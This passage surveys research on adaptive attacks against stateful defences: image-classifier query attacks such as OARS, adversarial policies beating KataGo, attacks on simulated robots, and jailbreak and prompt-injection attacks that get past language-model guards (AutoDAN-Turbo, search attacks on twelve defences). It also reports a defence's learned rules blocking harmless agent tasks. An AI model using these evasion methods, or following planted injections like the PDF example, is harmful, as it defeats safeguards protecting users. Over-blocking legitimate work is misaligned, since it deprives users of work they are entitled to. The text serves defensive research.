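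Blacklight, which Huiying Li and colleagues published in 2022, keeps one store for all users rather than one per account. It rounds an image's pixel values to coarse steps, cuts the image into short overlapping runs of pixels and computes a hash of each run, a code that is the same for identical runs and almost certainly different otherwise. Blacklight keeps 50 hashes per image as a fingerprint, and rejects a new image if about half of its hashes match those of an earlier one. Because of the rounding, many of the hashes stay the same when slight noise is added to an image.

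The store is finite, so Blacklight's designers propose wiping it about once a day. The wipe doesn't erase an attacker's own records, so a patient attacker could wait for each wipe before continuing. According to Feng and colleagues, the designers estimated that even the fastest successful attack would take about three years this way.

Feng and colleagues confirmed that Blacklight stopped existing attacks. They ran six on 100 images from each of three datasets, with a budget of 100,000 queries per image, and none succeeded on any image. They also tried query blinding, in which the attacker randomly rotates, shifts and zooms each image before sending it. Only Square benefited much. It succeeded on 14% to 33% of images, in about two queries on average, so it had usually finished successfully before Blacklight had many queries to compare. For the other attacks, transformations large enough to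 escape detection also made the answers too unreliable to guide the search.

### Using rejections as feedback

The ordinary attacks in these tests stopped at the first rejection. Feng and colleagues then built Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling, or OARS, which changes an existing attack in two ways. First, if Blacklight rejects a query, the attack draws another at random and continues. Second, it uses rejections to work out how far apart its queries need to be. It sends a batch of queries at one noise level, then raises the level if too many are rejected and lowers it otherwise. Each batch halves the range of possible noise levels, much as the best attacker halved the remaining framings in the earlier example. The only information about the defence that it has to store is a noise level or step size for each part of the attack.

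The table gives success rates against Blacklight, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. The original attacks all scored 0%. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, retries only | CIFAR-10, full OARS | ImageNet, retries only | ImageNet, full OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 99% (1,540) | 0% | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | 0% | 93% (218) | 0% | 84% (173) |
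| HSJA | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 0% | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | 0% | 98% (1,294) | 0% | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | 79% (48) | 81% (145) | 71% (204) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary | 7% (682) | 98% (3,302) | 28% (1,024) | 38% (4,262) |

For SurFree on CIFAR-10, nearly all of the improvement came from retrying after a rejection, and learning the right spacing added only two percentage points. For NES, HSJA and QEBA, retrying didn't help, and all of the improvement came from learning the spacing. These three attacks estimate a direction from many nearby images, so if the images are too close together, nearly every retry is rejected again. SurFree searches in random directions and doesn't need many nearby images.

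Blacklight made attacks only slightly more expensive. NES needs about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. At the $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries that commercial services charged, Blacklight added less than a dollar to the cost of a successful attack. The largest increase was about $18, for HSJA on ImageNet.

### Catching more attacks means more false alarms

Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold so that it also rejected images less similar to earlier queries. False alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of about a million ordinary pictures. Every OARS attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because OARS used the rejections to detect the change and spread its queries further apart.

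Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, put this trade-off into a formula. Their detector flags two images as too similar if their features are within some distance of each other. Let α_fp be the chance that it flags two unrelated natural images, and α_det the chance that it flags an attacker's noisy copy. Then

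$$\alpha_{\text{det}} \le \Pr\left[\,\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{\text{fp}}}\right]$$

Here δ is the attacker's random noise and ‖δ‖ is its length. M is the average distance between two natural images, and K_U and K_L are the largest and smallest factors by which the detector's features can stretch a distance. A lower false-alarm rate or wider noise makes the right-hand side smaller, which lowers the upper bound on detection.

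In practice, this ceiling is too high to constrain anyone. K_U is at least as large as K_L, so the theorem allows near-perfect detection until the noise is about as long as the distance between two unrelated pictures. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, that distance averaged about 20. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with standard deviation β has a length of about 55β. It would reach 20 only at β = 0.36, more than a third of the full brightness range, and noise that strong would ruin the picture. The theorem also assumes that features change smoothly with the image, but hashes don't.

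In experiments, Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar defence, PIHA, on two large image collections. At every noise level tested, catching more attack queries meant more false alarms. On ImageNet, both defences already performed poorly once β exceeded 0.01. Wider noise also hurt the attacker, because it gave a worse estimate of which way to move the image. The attacker therefore wants the narrowest noise that escapes detection, and the binary search in OARS looks for it.

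These false-alarm rates come from pictures drawn at random from a dataset, which are rarely alike. A security camera can send thousands of nearly identical frames. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, gave Blacklight 100 harmless sequences of 50 camera stills each. It flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. When they tuned it to flag none of these sequences, it caught only 53 and 41 of 100 attack sequences, down from all 100 with the original settings.

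A shared store causes more false alarms because it compares each user's pictures with everyone else's. Two strangers who submit the same popular photograph will look like one attacker. A defender could avoid this by working out which accounts belong to the same person, but that is hard in a live service.

### Looking for signs of learning

Lee and colleagues propose a way to distinguish an attacker's queries from a camera's. Their defence first collects groups of at least 15 similar images, much as Blacklight would. It then takes the probability the classifier gave one label for each image, in order of arrival, and runs a standard statistical test for whether later values depend on earlier ones. An attacker chooses each query based on previous answers, so these probabilities tend to drift. In effect, the defence tests for signs that the sender is using memory. It detected all 100 attack sequences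 on each dataset and flagged none of the camera stills.

Lee and colleagues also report that OARS never succeeded against their defence's similarity check within 50,000 queries per image. This is weak evidence that the defence is secure. They used only 20 images per dataset, so an attack with a true success rate of 14% would still have a one-in-twenty chance of failing on all of them. Their version of OARS also scored 0% against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reached 82% with HSJA and 98% with Boundary, so it may not have worked as well as the original. And they didn't test an attacker trying to hide the drift, for example by mixing in decoy images.

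They also found a way past Blacklight that requires almost no learning from rejections. The attacker alters one random pixel in each run of pixels by roughly one rounding step, which changes most of the hashes but barely changes the picture. This evasion is adaptive in the older sense, because it relies on knowing how Blacklight computes its fingerprints, but the search it protects still uses memory. Researchers continue to propose defences, such as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which is meant to counter adaptive attacks that use the classifier's scores.

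### When both sides learn

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained attackers and defenders against each other in what they call an Adversarial Markov Game. On each turn, a coin toss decides whether the attacker or an ordinary user sends the next image. The defender sees only the image. If it is close enough to the last image the defender judged hostile, the defender returns the second most likely label instead of the first. The defender learns this threshold through reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. The attacker uses the same method to learn how to set its noise, step size and similar quantities as the attack proceeds.

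The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 within 5,000 queries. BAGS is a decision-based attack that searches by educated guesswork. In the last four rows, the attackers could also disguise their queries with transformations such as rotation.

| Attack | Defence | HSJA | BAGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | None | 100% | 5% |
| Trained | None | 100% | 100% |
| Default settings | Default settings | 7% | 0% |
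| Trained against this defence | Default settings | 85% | 93% |
| Default settings | Trained against this attack | 0% | 0% |
| Trained against this defence | Trained earlier, then frozen | 2% | 30% |
| Trained earlier, then frozen | Trained against this attack | 0% | 0% |
| Trained together, best run for the attack | Trained together | 23% | 5% |
| Trained together, best run for the defence | Trained together | 1% | 0% |

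The HSJA results are the clearest evidence that a defence can look strong only because the attack isn't learning. HSJA succeeded every time with no defence, 7% of the time against the default defence, and 85% of the time after training. The BAGS results are harder to interpret because training raised BAGS's success rate from 5% to 100% even with no defence. Much of its improvement may therefore have come from better settings rather than from learning about the defence.

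The side that trained last usually did better, as expected if opponents can learn the weaknesses of any fixed strategy. When both sides trained together, the result varied from run to run. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, HSJA's success rate ranged from 0% in the defence's best run to 36% in the attack's best run.

These attackers have cross-episode memory, since what they learn in training carries over to the test images. The limit of 5,000 queries applies to each test episode and doesn't include training, whereas the query counts for OARS include the queries it uses to learn the spacing. An attacker who had to train against a live service would therefore need many more queries than the table shows.

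The defence never reveals when it rejects a query, so OARS lacks the feedback it was designed to use. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues let OARS treat any unwanted label as a rejection instead. They say their defence can "fully withstand" OARS, but the HSJA version of OARS succeeded 50% of the time before they retrained the defence against it and 5% afterwards. They hid Blacklight's rejections in the same way, but this didn't make Blacklight safe, because their own trained attacks still beat it 78% of the time with HSJA and 98% with BAGS.

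In these tests, returning false labels lowered accuracy for ordinary users by at most about half a percentage point. But the ordinary queries were again random pictures from the dataset, and someone sending camera frames might get wrong labels with no warning. Feng and colleagues point out that if a repeated image is enough to trigger a false label, an attacker could cause a mistake just by sending the same image twice.

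### Replaying a single mistake

Stateful defences try to disrupt the attacker's search, but an attacker who has found one mistake may not need to search again. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) describes an attack that sends ordinary test images until the classifier gets one wrong, then sends that image repeatedly. If the classifier's error rate is r, finding the first mistake takes 1/r queries on average. With a 2% error rate and 10,000 queries, the attacker needs about 50 to find a mistake and can use the rest to repeat it, so the classifier is wrong 99.51% of the time.

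The attacker needs memory only to recognise and keep an image that the model gets wrong. After that the attack is fixed, and anyone with a copy of the image can carry it out. Goodfellow's example is a detector of faked media. A propagandist can upload candidates from anonymous accounts until one passes as genuine, then spread it widely, with the detector's result appearing to confirm that it is real.

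Making the classifier more accurate doesn't solve the problem. To keep errors under this attack to 5% of 10,000 queries, its ordinary error rate would have to be about one in 10,000. Randomising its answers helps somewhat, because a mistake may not repeat. The attacker then has to keep a tally for each image and decide when to stop looking for a better one. But if the attacker finds an image for which the classifier's most likely answer is wrong, repeating that image can still produce errors more than half the time.

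Goodfellow's simplest defense is to store every image and refuse to classify any that is submitted again. An attacker then gains nothing by resubmitting a misclassified image, but legitimate users also repeat each other's queries, such as when two people check the same email for spam. An attacker can evade exact matching by adding a little noise, and the defender can respond by rejecting near matches, as Blacklight later did. Neither version stops an attacker with a private copy of the classifier, who can find 10,000 different misclassified images offline and submit each one once.

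Goodfellow argues that any fixed classifier is a "sitting duck", and that classifiers will have to keep changing after deployment so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. This is the moving blind spot from the hundred-framings example, and it too works only if the classifier changes faster than attackers can find new mistakes. Goodfellow suggests slowing attackers down by limiting the number of queries per user. The classifier can't change very much, because it still has to label ordinary pictures correctly. He presented this as a research agenda, with no experiments. Some defences for language models update themselves after attacks succeed, but Blacklight and the other image defences described here leave the classifier fixed and change only which queries it answers, or whether it answers truthfully.

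## Game-playing and control agents attacked by trained opponents

An attacker who wants to beat a game-playing agent can first train an opponent over many games against a frozen copy of the agent, which no longer learns. Researchers call this opponent an adversarial policy. It learns to make one victim play badly and may be very weak against others.

An early example comes from *Adversarial Policies* (2019). In a contest between two simulated humanoid robots, the victim wins if it crosses a finish line and its opponent wins otherwise. An ordinary opponent won 47% of episodes, while a trained adversary won 86% without ever standing up. The adversary was trained for less than 3% as many steps as the victim.

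An attacker can use a great deal of memory to find an attack and little or none to carry it out. During training, the adversary's weights act as memory across games, because each game changes how it plays later ones. Once the attacker freezes the weights, the adversary stops learning. It may also need no memory within a game, because it has nothing to track beyond the current state when the victim is fixed and has no memory.

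### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source Go program, chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players.

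Their adversary began with random weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and met stronger ones as it started to win. The researchers trained it only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of copying it. They also let it run KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early. A game ends when both players pass, and the computer Go rules gave KataGo no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. Training the adversary took about 20 GPU-days of compute, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

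Repeating the training against the repaired KataGo produced a different adversary. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Against the original KataGo it still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Its training used about 14% as much compute as KataGo's. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs.

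### Finding the attack and using it

A person can learn the ring attack by studying the adversary's games, without repeating the search that found it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, did this and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The same player also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, at 100,000 visits.

The frozen adversary transferred less well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, which were often not the moves these opponents played.

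That search also complicates the claim that a frozen adversary needs no memory. The adversary keeps nothing from one game to the next, but it queries a copy of the victim before every move. One later adversary won 81% of games with the search and 13% without it. Some of that difference comes from looking ahead, which would help any player, but an attacker needs a copy of the victim to search this way.

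### Defences that work until the adversary trains again

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack by starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary, built by Wang and colleagues, soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new networks, and it began winning again, still using a ring but in a slightly different way.

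Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. The first was iterated adversarial training, in which they alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary to beat it, for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the weakness came from the type of network.

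The table shows how often the adversaries won, with the victim's visits in brackets where the papers give them.

| Defence | Older adversary | Adversary after new training |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | Passing attack: 0% | Ring attack: 100% (no search), 95.7% (4,096) |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2023 | Original ring attack: 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| The same, to December 2023 | Original ring attack: 0% | New ring attack: 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536); "gift" attack: 91% (512) |
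| The same, to May 2024, with positions from both new attacks | Ring attack from the row above: 3% (4,096); gift attack: 0% (512) | Another ring attack: 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of iterated training | Adversary from the previous round: about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | Original ring attack: 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

More search makes a victim harder to beat, so where the new adversary faced more visits than the old one, the table understates how much the new training helped. Each defence stopped or nearly stopped the older attack, but then often lost to an adversary that had trained against it. The gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, gets KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position prevents it from recapturing.

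The vision transformer's training included no examples of the ring attack, so its 2.5% loss rate to the original adversary mostly shows that an attack fitted to one program may work badly on another. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the adversary won 78% of games against the transformer, which had taken 563 GPU-days to train.

Starting from an old adversary's weights gave the attacker a head start. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network was built from one trained a year earlier and needed 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of the network's own training. Tseng and colleagues also gave an adversary less of a head start against the KataGo that had been through nine rounds. They trained it from an early checkpoint that didn't yet use rings and had never played against this defence. It developed its own ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The adversary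 that had taken part in all nine rounds won 59% at 4,096, but it had also received about five times as much training, so its advantage may have come from its experience with this victim or simply from more computing.

The defender was also stateful, because each round's KataGo trained on data that included games from all the earlier rounds. This helps explain why it could beat earlier adversaries as well as the latest. But after nine rounds, KataGo lost 66% of games to the undefended version it had started from. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

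A human amateur can defend against the ring attacks almost every time by capturing the small group of stones inside the ring. KataGo didn't learn this general rule despite seeing many examples. Tseng and colleagues suggest training on a much larger variety of attacks, or using a stateful defence that updates the victim while an adversary is trying to learn its weaknesses.

### What a frozen victim can show

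A frozen victim is a worst case for the defender because it repeats the same mistake as often as the attacker wants to practise exploiting it. A deployed system might change between attempts, or its operator might notice a player who keeps losing in strange ways. The Go studies report how much computing time the attacker used and set no limit on queries. They show that an attacker with a copy of KataGo and enough computing can find weaknesses in it, but not how long a stranger would take to find them by playing KataGo over the internet.

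A defence may survive a trained adversary only because the adversary was poorly trained. In rounds five, six and eight of the iterated training, the adversaries did poorly and the victims looked robust, but the final adversary beat all three victims. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to withstand attacks, warns that an attacker trained alongside its victim may stop improving, so that the victim overfits to a weak opponent. To try to avoid this, the paper rewards the attacker for causing safety failures as well as for lowering the victim's score.

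Ordinary matches aren't enough to show how well an agent withstands an opponent trained to exploit it. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents for a card game were closely matched against each other, but their results against such an opponent differed by 28 points. That comparison used only one training run per defence, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

An adversary can also succeed in a way that reveals nothing about the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) uses a game in which every victim scores zero if its partner refuses to collect coins. An adversary rewarded only for hurting the victim learns to refuse. When the researchers ruled out this self-sabotage, the adversary found a real weakness in one victim, which assumed that the two players would always move around each other clockwise. That victim scored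 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the adversary. In Go, self-sabotage wouldn't help the adversary, because one player's loss is the other's win.

### Falsified observations in simulated robots

Researchers have run similar tests on agents that control simulated walking machines. Here the adversary usually tampers with the agent's observations, as in the state-adversarial model, and can alter each measurement only slightly. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train such adversaries against frozen agents. On Ant, a four-legged walker, an ordinary agent scored 5,687 with no attack and 268 under the strongest earlier attack. The trained adversary lowered the score to −872 by making the agent walk backwards.

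They then used these adversaries for defence by training the agent and an adversary in turns. They also gave some agents an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of what it has observed. Another defence, SA-PPO, penalises the agent during training when small changes in its observations cause large changes in its actions. The table gives each agent's average score under the most damaging of six kinds of attack, including adversaries trained against that agent, with the first row included for comparison.

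| Training | Agent's memory | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Ordinary | None | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Ordinary | LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| SA-PPO | None | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| Alternating with an adversary | None | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| Alternating with an adversary | LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
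| Alternating, plus a penalty like SA-PPO's | LSTM | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

An LSTM barely helped agents with ordinary training, and on HalfCheetah it made the result worse. Agents that trained against an adversary did better with an LSTM on all four tasks, though some scores varied so much between episodes that the smaller differences are weak evidence. Alternating training alone barely protected the Ant agent, which needed the penalty as well.

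The scores may overstate how robust the LSTM agents are. Zhang and colleagues define their adversary as a function of the current state, and an adversary that also remembered earlier steps might do more damage to an agent with memory.

### Attacks that push steadily in one direction

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, gave LSTMs to both the agents and the adversaries. They also changed what the adversary could do. Most earlier models let it push an agent hard one way at one step and hard the other way at the next, which is a poor model of wind. Liang and colleagues limit both the size of each perturbation p_t and how much it can change from one step to the next:

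$$\|p_t\| \le \epsilon, \qquad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar{\epsilon}$$

The limit on how much the adversary's push can change per step is usually a fifth of the limit on the push's size, so the adversary needs at least ten steps to go from a full push in one direction to a full push in the opposite one. It also needs within-episode memory to stay within the limit on change.

An adversary without the second limit can still make the same steady pushes, so its best attack must do at least as much damage as the best restricted one. Yet against WocaR-PPO, a defence built to resist worst-case attacks, trained adversaries did more damage with a tight limit and less as Liang and colleagues relaxed it. The unrestricted adversaries had evidently failed to find their best attack. Liang and colleagues suggest that the limit helps by narrowing the search, and that a walking robot has more trouble correcting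 for a steady push than for alternating ones. A defence can therefore pass a test against a nominally stronger attacker because that attacker is harder to train.

The researchers' own defence, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of agents and adversaries. In each round, a new agent trains against a mixture of the existing adversaries, and a new adversary trains against a mixture of the existing agents. GRAD's agents trained against adversaries with the step-to-step limit. For testing, the researchers trained new adversaries from scratch against each finished agent, with and without the limit.

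GRAD scored 45% higher on average than the best competing defence when linked perturbations altered the agent's observations. On the Humanoid task, when the adversary altered the agent's actions, GRAD led by 40% against a limited adversary and 17% against an unlimited one. One competing agent had also trained in alternation with a limited adversary, so GRAD's lead over that agent can't be due only to training against this kind of attack. Longer training may explain part of the lead, since GRAD trained for 10 to 20 million steps, depending on the task, and the alternating defences trained for 2 to 10 million.

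### A defender that learns between episodes

*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents PROTECTED, which keeps adjusting during the test, whereas all the defences above finish learning before it begins. PROTECTED is designed to avoid the usual drawback of preparing for the worst attacker, which is that the agent becomes cautious and performs poorly when the attack is weak or absent.

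Before the test, PROTECTED builds a small set of policies, looking for ones such that no mixture of the others does as well against every permitted attacker. During the test, it draws one policy at random at the start of each episode, uses it throughout and records the total reward. It then gives more weight to policies that have earned more, after correcting for how often it tried each one. These weights give the defender memory across episodes. If a tester wiped them after every episode, PROTECTED would go back to choosing each policy with equal probability.

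For N policies, T episodes and H steps per episode, with a reward of at most 1 per step, Liu and colleagues bound the average regret:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]}{T} \le 2H\sqrt{\frac{N \log N}{T}} + \text{Gap}$$

The gap is the most the defender could lose against any single attacker by using the best policy in its set instead of the best possible policy. With five policies, the first term takes about 13,000 episodes to fall to 5% of the maximum reward, although this is a worst-case bound and learning may be faster in practice. A larger set can reduce the gap but takes longer to learn from. Liu and colleagues also prove that no efficient guarantee of this kind is possible if the defender has to compete directly with every possible policy. Their proof assumes an attacker that can make very different situations look alike, so it may not apply when the attacker can alter each measurement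 only slightly.

PROTECTED reportedly improved performance on simulated control tasks, both with and without attacks, and adapted to attackers that changed during the test. Its guarantee is weaker than it looks against an attacker that also has memory, because external regret ignores how the attacker would have responded to a different policy. An attacker could hold back while PROTECTED shifts weight towards a policy it can beat, then exploit that policy until the weights move again.

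## Language models tested with fixed and with learning attacks

An attacker has to train an opponent over many games to beat KataGo, but an attacker facing a language model can often have a second language model read each refusal and write a better prompt instead. This has made learning attacks practical for ordinary tests, and researchers have used them to recheck defences that had done well against fixed prompts.

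The tests cover two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for a user. For example, an attacker might hide a sentence in a PDF instructing an email assistant to delete its user's messages. The user is the victim, and the attacker may never see the model's replies. An attacker who plants an instruction to send money may see only the payments that arrive.

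### What the attacking programs remember

PAIR, a jailbreak program from 2023, has a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt for a target model that it can only query. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes this as a conversation with many rounds, so the attacking model can look back at its past attempts when it writes the next one. X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to attack over many turns of conversation and revises its plans in response to the target's replies. If an episode covers all the attempts at one harmful request, both PAIR and X-Teaming use within-episode memory.

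AutoDAN-Turbo also has cross-episode memory. It keeps its library of strategies from one harmful request to the next, so what it learns from one request can help with a quite different one.

### One guard against four attacks

In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tested the same defences with both fixed and learning attacks. Their main target was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, and they took the harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. One defence was Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens user input.

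| Attack | Attacker's memory | Success, no defence | Success, Llama Guard 3 | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | None | 25.9% | 2.8% | 89% |
| Precomputed attack prompts | None | 25.6% | 8.2% | 68% |
| X-Teaming | Within an episode | 50.0% | 39.9% | 20% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Across episodes | 98.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |

The guard made almost no difference against AutoDAN-Turbo, but a tester who ran only the first two attacks would conclude that it stops most harmful requests.

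With no guard in place, the precomputed prompts did no better than direct requests. PAIR and similar programs had written them earlier, presumably for other models, and the test reused them unchanged. The fixed tests therefore measured how the guard handles direct requests and old attack prompts.

The other defences didn't all follow this pattern. DRIFT, designed to stop prompt injections, removed 7% of successes on direct requests, 19% under AutoDAN-Turbo and none under X-Teaming.

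### Fifty attempts against one

The table doesn't show how much of the guard's failure was due to the attacker's memory, because the attacks also differed in strength and in number of queries. AutoDAN-Turbo could make up to 50 queries for each request, whereas a precomputed prompt isn't revised after a refusal. A learning attack may also write better prompts from the start.

Repeated attempts could produce a similar result even without learning. Suppose an attacker with no memory made 50 independent attempts at each request, and each attempt had the same chance of success as a precomputed prompt, 25.6% with no defence and 8.2% with the guard. The attacker would succeed at least once on almost every request without the guard and on 98.6% of requests with it. The guard would then remove 1.4% of successes, compared with 68% for a single attempt. In practice some requests are much harder than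 others, so repetition would probably achieve less.

A success rate after 50 attempts can also fail to show a guard's effect. In one run of 100 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 4.1 iterations to get through with no defence and 5.7 with Llama Guard 3. The guard slowed the attack, but too little to matter with a budget of 50 attempts. To measure the effect of memory, a tester would have to keep the attack and the budget the same and wipe the attacker's stored memory.

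### Models that resist learning attacks better

Le and colleagues ran the two learning attacks on two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The next table also includes SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules in a store built before the test, and the paper's own defence, SED.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 17.8% |
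| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 14.9% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

Switching from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to either of the other models reduced attack success more than adding Llama Guard 3 or SafeHarbor did. The attacker with more memory was not always more dangerous. AutoDAN-Turbo has more memory than X-Teaming, but X-Teaming was more successful on Kimi K3. Llama Guard 3 reduced X-Teaming's successes on that model by 45%, so a frozen guard can be useful against an attacker that learns.

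The paper leaves out the fixed-attack results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 because those attacks rarely worked even with no defence. Without these results, readers can't make a before-and-after comparison like the one for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A tester using only fixed attacks would have found very little wrong with the two models, though they still failed on 16% to 30% of requests under learning attacks.

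### A defence that stores its failures

Self-Evolving Defense (SED) is a stateful defence that keeps a memory across episodes without changing the model's weights. After each episode, a separate call to the agent's model acts as a judge and reads everything the user, the agent and its tools produced. If the judge decides the agent did something harmful, SED stores a record of the failure and has the model write up to three rules from it. Each rule covers when it applies, what warning signs to look for and how to respond. SED merges related rules under more general ones. For each new request, SED adds the three most relevant rules and the general rules above them to the agent's instructions.

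On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SED prevented 82% of the attacks that had succeeded with AutoDAN-Turbo and 84% of those with X-Teaming. Most of the reduction came from storing past failures and showing the agent similar ones, which cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98.0% to 42.3%. Turning the failures into rules lowered it to 28.1%, and organising the rules lowered it to 17.8%. The extra model calls alone don't explain the result, because GuardAgent, which uses the same model to check each action against a fixed specification, still let AutoDAN-Turbo succeed 87.8% of the time.

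In another experiment, Le and colleagues froze SED's memory after 100 requests while X-Teaming kept attacking GLM-5.2. Over the whole run, X-Teaming succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen memory and 9.4% when SED kept learning. Most of the benefit came from rules that SED had learned before its memory was frozen.

SED starts each benchmark with an empty memory and learns from the same requests it is scored on. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded mainly on the early requests, before SED had many rules. A longer sequence of similar attacks would therefore tend to make SED look better, and a sudden change in the type of attack would probably make it look worse. Le and colleagues acknowledge that SED may be less effective against attacks unlike those it has seen.

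The rules can also hinder legitimate work. On harmless tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, the agent's score fell from 67.3% to 63.1%. Some of these tasks involve steps that look harmful on their own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked them as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks. An attacker might deliberately fill the memory with rules that make the agent useless. Another might look for harmful answers that the judge doesn't recognise, because those leave no record.

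All these results come from SED's designers, who published them in September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to attack SED. The two learning attacks could adapt to SED's answers, but neither was designed to exploit its memory. The paper mentions that poisoned memories can compromise agents that learn from experience, but reports no such attack on SED. It also notes that full records of the AutoDAN-Turbo runs were unavailable, which makes the results against that attack harder to check.

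### Twelve defences attacked again

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had claimed that attacks almost never succeeded. The paper on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, an agent uses tools to complete office and travel tasks while reading planted instructions.

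For eight of the defences, the researchers used a search attack that keeps a database of past injections and their scores. A language model uses a selection of these, along with the target's responses, to write new injections. The search can make up to 800 queries per scenario, but usually stops improving after 100 to 200. The table compares this attack with AgentDojo's standard fixed injection. The target is Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the MetaSecAlign row, where the defence is itself a model.

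| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 0% | 71% |
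| MELON | Runs the agent twice with different requests and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 5% | 96% |

The other four defences did no better. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. It also succeeded every time against StruQ, another training method, and Data Sentinel, which checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret key.

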